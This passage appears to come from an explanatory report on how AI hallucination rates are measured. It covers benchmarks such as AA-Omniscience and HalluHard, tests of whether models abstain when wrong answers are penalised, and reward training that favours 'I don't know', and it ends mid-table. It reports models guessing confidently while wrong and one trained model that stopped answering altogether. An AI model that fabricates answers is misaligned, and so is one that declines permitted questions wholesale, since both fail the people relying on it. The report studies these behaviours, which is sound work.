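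The main benchmarks count all wrong or unsupported statements together, including confabulations, learned misconceptions and slips, so each figure is an upper bound on how often the model confabulates on that kind of question.

### Hard questions without a search engine

The 12% comes from a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. It also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard. The model being tested has no web search or documents. The prompt instructs it to answer only if it is confident and states that declining is better than being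 wrong.

A second model grades the answers. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies only that it isn't certain of the value, the question counts as not attempted. That grade applies only when the model gives no answer, so "possibly 28.0, but I'm not sure" should count as wrong, although it isn't a confabulation.

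Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted. Then:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, drops questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Out of 100 questions, then, it gets 79 right and 12 wrong, because 79 − 12 = 67. The other nine are partial answers or refusals. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. (Rounding in the published figures means that the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

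| What a reader may want to know | Calculation | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model know the answer? | correct ÷ all questions | 79% |
| How often does a question get a wrong answer? | wrong ÷ all questions | about 12% |
| If the model gives an answer, how likely is it to be wrong? | wrong ÷ questions answered | 12–13% |
| If the model doesn't get the answer right, how often does it state a wrong one? | wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted) | about 57% |

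People who rely on a chatbot for facts mostly care about the 12% or 13%, while the 57% is more useful to developers who want to know what the model does when it doesn't know the answer, such as whether it will use a search tool instead of guessing. A reader who takes the 57% to mean that most of Fable's answers are false overestimates its errors nearly fivefold.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the board, at about 4%. Whatever their accuracy, they are wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's share. They also get fewer questions right than Fable. The three highest net scores all belong to Fable 5.2 at different settings, and the lowest of those is 64, so neither Gemini model scores above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that means each answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly. On nearly all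 of the rest, at least a third of the total, each declined or gave only a partial answer.

A user's choice among these should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score gives a wrong answer the same weight as a right one. If each wrong answer subtracted two points instead of one, and the models kept answering as before, Fable would drop to 55 and a Gemini model could score as high as 63.

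### How the hallucination rate misleads

The hallucination rate can rise while a model improves, because it is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either gets wrong or declines. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 20/50, or 40%. If its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions the old model declined, and nothing else changes, it gets 20 wrong and declines 10, so its rate is 20/30, or 67%.

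The rate can also exaggerate a small change. In September, using the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, and these figures imply that wrong answers rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions and added as many right answers as wrong ones, so the net score did not change.

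A model can also get a very low rate by declining to answer almost every question. On the board that Artificial Analysis showed in September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is now third, at 8%. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in November 2025.

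That reflects the models of 2025 more than the scoring. The leader then, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 36% of questions right and about 31% wrong, for a net score of 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% right and, with a hallucination rate of 81%, about half of all questions wrong. Fable 5.2 has cut the share of wrong answers to 12% on a harder set of questions, a very large improvement in a year.

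Small differences in scores still call for caution. Anthropic's software can send questions flagged by its safety filters to a different model, so some of the answers behind Fable's scores came from another model. When Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) saw this happen in about 8% of tasks across its main set of tests, mostly on scientific questions. Fable 5's net score was 40 then, but the September figures give a score of about 43. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August, which may explain the difference.

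Deliberate training on the questions seems a smaller worry. Some questions are public, but when version 1.1 launched in October, 86 models' net scores on those were on average within 0.2 points of their scores on the private ones.

### Long answers with citations

Most people ask chatbots for explanations rather than obscure facts, and then ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in such conversations, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. For law, research and medicine, the prompt requires the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim.

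In those three fields, an automated judge checks up to five claims from each answer. It looks for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and marks the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge instead looks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and marks the whole answer as hallucinated if it finds even one.

Fan and colleagues report these hallucination rates, in per cent, for the two models they tested both with and without web search:

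| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Code | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Both models date from late 2025 and have several successors, so the exact figures are no longer current, but the pattern is more likely to last. Web search helped a great deal with research and medicine, but it did not help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in programming.

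Search also fixed bad references much better than it fixed unsupported content. On the research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. So a model with search seldom invents a paper, but it quite often misreports a real one. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation is correct, but SimpleQA's makers chose questions whose answers should not change over time. Such errors occurred partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs.

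Opus 4.5's average of 60% counts true claims with the wrong source attached as hallucinations, so it is not the share of what the model wrote that was false. The average also combines shares of claims, for law, research and medicine, with a share of whole answers, for code. The judge makes mistakes too. On a sample of just over 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

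The questions are also deliberately obscure. Half of the research questions came from papers with between 5 and 30 citations. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, an older test that asks for long answers about well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 family has a hallucination rate as low as about 1% without browsing. On HalluHard, models from the same family averaged between 65% and 85%. A model's error rate therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, and anyone quoting one should say what the questions were about.

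Errors also built up during a conversation, except in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to get narrower and easier. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. This resembles the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found within single answers.

Fan and colleagues ran a separate test with 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but little known. The models declined more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was real, perhaps because an obscure paper can be just familiar enough to keep a model from declining. They also declined far more often on these short questions than in long answers, so a low confabulation rate on a quiz may not carry over to essays.

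Some "hallucination rates" measure whether a model stays faithful to text it has been given, for example when it writes a summary, rather than whether it answers correctly from memory. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes one such leaderboard, which the company Vectara has run since 2023. A model could score perfectly on it and still invent every birthday it is asked to recall.

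### Getting it right every time

An average also doesn't show whether a model makes the same errors each time or different ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark released in November, measured this on tasks that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four closely related tasks. In one task, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

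Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and each solved every group of related prompts at least once. But they were right every time, across repeated runs and related prompts, for only 85.8% of groups on average. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) attributes the best score, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

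Independent errors can explain a drop of that size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row with probability 0.97⁴, or 89%. The 97% figure matters for someone who asks a question once, but a company that runs the same task thousands of times without anyone checking the results needs the stricter 89% figure.

The best model still fails on roughly one in thirteen groups of prompts, which Rojas describes as one in thirteen easy questions. The prompts are not typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries. The benchmark also has only a limited bearing on confabulation, because 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception tasks, where a model may, for example, misread a picture and miscount the mugs in it.

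Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots give consistent answers to the kinds of questions that voters and benefit claimants ask. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. These 22 ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Staff judged whether the answers were accurate, up to date, open about sources and uncertainty, balanced, and consistent from day to day.

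Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes gave out-of-date policies or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. Twenty-two questions are too few for a reliable error rate, and the model probably learned an out-of-date benefit rule rather than making it up. The inconsistency still matters to anyone who tests a chatbot by asking it a few questions once, because a chatbot that answers correctly one day is less likely than a reference book to give the same answer the next.

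### One model, two rates

Outsiders also often cannot tell how developers produced their own figures. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement for *Fortune*. Early that afternoon, the announcement listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening they were back to 4.2% and 12.2%.

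Astra clearly did better than Sol in both versions, but the first pair of figures implies that OpenAI had cut the rate by about two-thirds, while the second implies a cut of nearly four-fifths.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the particular run. That is believable, and Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that late changes are not unusual. But a variation of a few percentage points is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. According to the announcement, each score was also the highest achieved across reasoning effort levels, so the figures may not describe the model that most ChatGPT users get.

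Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document for Astra gave barely any details of the hallucination test and omitted the number of items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the change from 4.2% to 2% was meaningful. On a 200-item test, it would be a drop from about eight errors to four, which could easily be luck, but on a 10,000-item test it would be a drop from 420 to 200, which would be very unlikely to happen by luck.

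## Do models guess less when told that wrong answers cost points?

Telling a model that wrong answers lose points usually makes it guess a little less, but the size of the penalty makes little difference. In tests of models released up to early 2026, most kept answering questions they were likely to get wrong, even when one error cancelled out a hundred correct answers. The wording of the option to decline often mattered more than the number of points at stake.

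These tests change only the prompt. Developers can also use the same scoring rule as a reward during training, which changes the model itself.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, a model with a 5% chance of getting a birthday right earns 0.05 points on average by stating a date and nothing by answering "I don't know". Guessing is therefore better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They also checked ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for answers like "I don't know". Under its grading instructions, such an answer may still score lower than a fair one that contains hallucinations.

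Two OpenAI models' results on the factual quiz SimpleQA show how the scoring method affects rankings. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% of the questions right and GPT-5 mini got 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks first by accuracy. But o4-mini got 76.8% of the questions wrong and GPT-5 mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5 mini declined to answer the other 63.2%.

When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5 mini almost stopped declining to answer. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its errors rose to 76.7%. Assuming its original answers stayed the same, only about 9% of its extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the original answers. It had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, which does not raise an accuracy score.

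### When is a guess worth making?

Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost *L* points. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the model should answer only if

*p* > *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

The number *t* is the confidence threshold. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore make different choices under different penalties:

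| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Expected score for answering at *p* = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving one point for a right answer, zero for a wrong one and *t* points for abstaining. If *t* is 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining.

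The rule only helps a model whose estimate of *p* is reasonably accurate. Suppose a model puts its chance of being right at 95% when it is really 60%. With a penalty of 9, it will follow the rule and answer, losing three points per question on average. A very low score therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the penalty.

Some penalties are too small to discourage much guessing. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) uses a traditional formula for multiple-choice exams, which deducts 1/(*N* − 1) points for a wrong answer when there are *N* options. With four options, the penalty is a third of a point and the threshold for answering is 25%. A blind guess succeeds at the same rate, so anyone who can rule out one option should answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives four points for a correct answer and deducts between half a point and two points for a wrong one, which puts the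 threshold between 11% and 33%. Its questions have no correct option left, though models can't tell this from the scoring rule. Models that abstain probably do so more because they notice the right answer is missing than because they weigh the penalty.

### Putting the scoring rule in the question

A penalty the model isn't told about cannot affect its answers on the test. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. One reason they give is that the right threshold for guessing depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit, so a good model should be able to guess at the first and hold back on the second.

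In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They also tested a filtering check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the average score per question when a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with the consistency check |
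|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and with one exception they abstained more each time the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative scores without the consistency check, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question.

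The experiment was mainly meant to show how open rubrics change developers' incentives. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the consistency check lowered a model's score, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro, because it discarded some correct answers along with the wrong ones. With open rubrics, it raised the score at every penalty, including zero, where the model is told never to abstain and the check picks the better of the two answers. A company that cared about its leaderboard rank would therefore have a reason to adopt the check. This seems a good argument for changing the tests, though Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

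### Raising the penalty to 100

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less response to penalties. Their test, RiskEval, varies the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. Over that range, the confidence a model should need before answering rises from 9% to 99%. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on school-level maths problems (GSM8K), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. The models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose, and they still answered almost every question.

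The models' stated confidence also stayed much the same whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini's confidence averaged 67% across penalties of 10 and above, where answering improves the expected score only if confidence is at least 91%. Its choice to answer or abstain matched what its stated confidence implied only 26% of the time. Instructing it to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

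Wang and colleagues then took each model's answer and stated confidence, and withheld the answer whenever the confidence was below the threshold. On a scale where always abstaining scores 0 and getting everything wrong scores about −1, this improved GPT-5 mini from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17 at the high penalties. This shows that the stated confidence contained information the models had not used when deciding whether to answer. All ten models still scored below zero on this exam because they were too confident. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and was off by about 50 percentage points.

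Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, got similar results from 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Their paper is mainly about training, but it first tests prompting alone, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 and a control with no stated penalty. For 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams, they listed "I don't know" as option E. The models never chose it in about 70,000 answers across all conditions, even though they were wrong on 6% to 36% of the questions.

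The models did sometimes abstain on graduate-level science questions in the same format. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. The models could evidently use option E, and a few used it more as the penalty rose, but only on questions they found hard.

One maths problem shows how a model can consider the penalty and answer anyway. It concerned two people's salaries, and DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question didn't say how much one of them had risen. With five points at stake, it wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know". It then gave a total of 99,076.92, which the grader marked wrong. (The answer key may be at fault here, since this is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%.)

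### Two words that matter more than the penalty

The most careful test of the open-rubric wording is Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). It covers 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, from three stages in the training of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Moon asked them short factual questions and told them, in Kalai and colleagues' wording, to abstain if their chance of being right was below a given threshold. In some prompts, Moon also told them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain".

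At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more.

This could partly be a ceiling effect, because an abstention rate that starts at 93% has little room to rise. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line added, and the higher threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points. Without the line, the 12 checkpoints abstained 5.5 points less at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5. On an average of 13.5% of the questions, and on 40% for one checkpoint, a model declined at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent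 unless its estimate of its chances of being right had changed.

A high abstention rate can therefore make a model seem to follow the scoring rule when it is responding to two words. But the flat rate doesn't prove that a model ignored the rule, because one that gives itself less than a 50% chance on nearly every question should decline nearly all of them at all three thresholds. If that is what happened, the estimates were far too low in some cases. OLMo 3, for example, declined 97% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, but got 32% of those same questions right when forced to answer.

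Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found a similar pattern with rewards for abstaining. They asked GPT-5 mini 14,267 questions from PopQA, which includes many little-known facts. They gave one point for a right answer, deducted one for a wrong answer, and varied the points for "I don't know". If that reward is *r* and the probability of being right is *p*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *r*, so the threshold for answering is (1 + *r*)/2.

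| Points for "I don't know" | Threshold | Share of questions answered | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 50% | 84.8% | 48.6% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 41.8% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 40.0% |

Mentioning a small reward for abstaining cut the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points, but quadrupling the reward cut it by only four more. In the last row, a well-calibrated model that followed the rule would be wrong on fewer than 10% of the questions it answered, but GPT-5 mini was wrong on 40%. The penalty mattered even less. With a reward of 0.4 points, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left the error rate among answers at about 42%.

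General advice had an effect beyond that of the points. The full I-CALM prompt states the payoffs, asks for a confidence figure, and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4, it reduced GPT-5 mini's wrong answers from about 52 per 100 questions to 20, compared with simply asking the question. Right answers also fell, from 45 to 36. For many purposes that is a worthwhile result, and it needs no retraining. But for this model, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better. At the same coverage, 32% of the remaining answers were wrong, compared with 36% for the full prompt.

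The same prompt can also affect models very differently. When Zong and colleagues simply told models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, answered 0.2%. A prompt that a developer has tested on only one model could therefore make another decline almost every question.

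### Does confidence affect the decision at all?

Despite these flat results, abstention is connected to a model's confidence, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded the probability each model gave to the option it chose. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

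GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round, when it could not yet abstain, was a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty was. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They compared its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions to find a direction that separated the two, then shifted its activity along that direction while it answered new questions. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without any shift, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

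This shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but the researchers may not have isolated confidence. They sorted the questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option, so the direction they found may partly represent an inclination to choose option five. Changing that inclination would change abstention even if it had nothing to do with confidence. The first-round predictions avoid this problem, but they are only correlations.

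Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain unless they were more than *T*% confident, with *T* ranging from 0 to 100. GPT-4o did abstain more as *T* rose, unlike most of the models in the penalty tests, but it applied a distorted version of the rule. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

*T* = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

GPT-4o switched from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 46% when it was 80% confident, and at about 10% when it was 60% confident. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at 80% and 60%, so GPT-4o was far too cautious. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a blind guess among four options would be right 25% of the time.

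The wording may explain some of this caution. Abstaining in this experiment meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more attractive than scoring zero. Wording certainly affected Gemma, which hardly abstained under the original instructions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%, so the result shows only that Gemma can respond to a threshold, not that it usually will.

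### Habit, probability or comparison

To follow a scoring rule, a model must have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, compare it with the threshold, and abstain when the estimate is too low. A failure at any of these steps could produce the results above.

Many models never decline to answer, probably because they have had little practice at it. Most tests and much of training reward answers, and the 70,000 medical answers without a single "I don't know" look like the result. But when Moon's extra line did get models to abstain, the threshold still made no difference to how often they did. Lack of practice therefore can't explain why the abstention rate stays the same when the stakes change.

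Inaccurate probability estimates explain much of the damage at high penalties. In one experiment, Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, converted the result into a probability using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold himself. At a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the models using the "I abstain" line answered only 7%, with 82% accuracy. Moon's method scored higher for all 12 checkpoints at 0.5, but had no clear advantage at 0.75. When he tuned the conversion on ordinary trivia and used it on PopQA's more obscure facts, it did worse at 0.75 than always abstaining. The models' judgments of their own answers are reliable enough to help at moderate penalties, but not to pick out answers that are 90% likely to be right.

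However, bad confidence estimates alone should not keep the abstention rate constant as the threshold rises. An overconfident model that applied the rule would still decline more often, unless hardly any of its estimates lay between the old threshold and the new one. In RiskEval, GPT-5 mini answered many questions that it should have declined because its stated confidence was too low.

The best evidence that models fail to make the comparison comes from testing parts of the task separately. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, so answering could never help. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble among four boxes and kept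 the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time, which shows they could do the arithmetic when they didn't also have a question to answer.

Splitting the work into three prompts, one to answer, one to estimate confidence and one to decide, also helped. With a penalty of 8, it raised GPT-4o's average score on the science questions from −3.21 to −0.05. But when penalties were small, it lowered the average score across the models, partly because some models declined questions they should have guessed on. This can happen even with a large penalty. In one answer that Wu and colleagues reproduce, the model put its confidence at 95% but decided that a possible loss of eight points was too great. The expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so it should have answered.

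Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, told it that the answer had, for example, an 80% chance of being correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain under each threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. When he posed the same problem without a question, they averaged 0.18. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with the question present, but the threshold had almost no effect on them when they had to estimate their own chance of being correct.

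Bigger penalties change so little for small and mid-sized models most likely because these models don't compare their confidence with the threshold while they are also working on a question. The four leading models in the *Nature* case study, however, did abstain more as the threshold rose. Their losses at high penalties could come from overconfidence, from comparing their confidence with the threshold poorly, or from both, and total scores don't show which.

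### Which models have these tests covered?

The newest flagship models in these studies are the four in the *Nature* case study, all released in the second half of 2025. RiskEval used mostly smaller or cheaper models from 2025, and the 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues prompted date from 2024 and 2025. Zong and colleagues included one small model from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their appendix lists GPT-5.5's identifier for the model they call GPT-5 mini, but its low accuracy suggests it was the smaller model. Moon's study is recent, but its models have at most 32 billion weights, and he warns that the results may not apply to leading models.

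Some of the tests also left the model little or no room to reason. Kumaran and colleagues limited GPT-4o's replies to three tokens, and Zong and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini at its minimal reasoning setting. More reasoning might help a model compare its confidence with a threshold, but reasoning models did no better in the tests with stated penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were among the least responsive to the penalties.

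None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, which has tested newer models, includes an instruction that declining to answer is better than being wrong, and some of these models now decline often. But every model gets the same instruction, so the benchmark can't show whether any of them would become more cautious if the penalty for an error were nine points instead of one.

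## Can training reward a model for admitting ignorance?

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" by penalizing wrong answers. In experiments on small open models, this often cut wrong answers by more than half, a far bigger change than most models made when researchers only stated a penalty in the prompt. The trained models usually lost between none and about half of their right answers, but one trained with a very large penalty stopped answering altogether. The method depends on a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones, because the model learns whatever the grader rewards.

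### How a reward for right answers teaches guessing

In reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, the model usually answers each question several times. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that question, and less likely if it is below.

If only right answers earn a point, training can make a model less likely to say "I don't know", but never more likely. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question about someone's birthday. If seven are wrong dates and one is "I don't know", all eight score zero and training changes nothing. If one of the dates is right, the average score rises to 1/8, and training makes the answers that scored below it less likely, including "I don't know".

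*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effect in released models. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the question omits the dog's weight. A response counted as abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. The paper compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from and found that reasoning training cut abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where such training helps most.

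Those two models learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rewards. Tülu 3, an open model family, provides more direct evidence because it has a saved version from each stage of post-training. The earlier stages, which used example answers and human preferences, mostly made the models abstain more often. The last stage, reinforcement learning on maths and other tasks with checkable answers, made them abstain less often.

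The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. The models seem to fail at acting on their doubt, and a reward that never favours abstaining doesn't train them to do so.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with a newer small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement what changed in training between the two, so the comparison shows that a model can guess far less with little loss of accuracy, but not how to achieve this.

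Hallucination rates have fallen far since then, and Google's Gemini 4 models now have the lowest on AA-Omniscience, at about 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) notes that Carbon's rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so Carbon did not achieve it by declining nearly every question. *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (凤凰网, 2026), a launch report on a Chinese news site, states that Google says it has continued to make progress against fabrication. Neon, a later Gemini 4 model, reportedly had a record low rate in internal tests on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The report gives no cause, so Gemini 4's low rate is not evidence for any particular kind of training.

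### Three grades instead of two

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. In the birthday example with seven wrong dates, the average reward is now −7/8. "I don't know" scores well above that, so training makes it more likely.

More generally, if a group of *n* answers contains *r* right ones and *w* wrong ones, the average reward is (*r* − *w*)/*n*. Abstaining, which earns zero, beats the average whenever *w* is larger than *r*. A one-point penalty for wrong answers therefore sets the confidence threshold at 50%. The model never has to state its confidence, because the training software in effect estimates it by counting right and wrong answers.

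Wei and colleagues trained two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models from memory and with retrieved documents. For comparison, they also trained a second version of each model with a two-grade reward. Each cell shows the percentages of new CRAG questions that the model got right, got wrong and declined.

| Model | Before training | Two-grade reward | Three-grade reward |
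|---|---|---|---|
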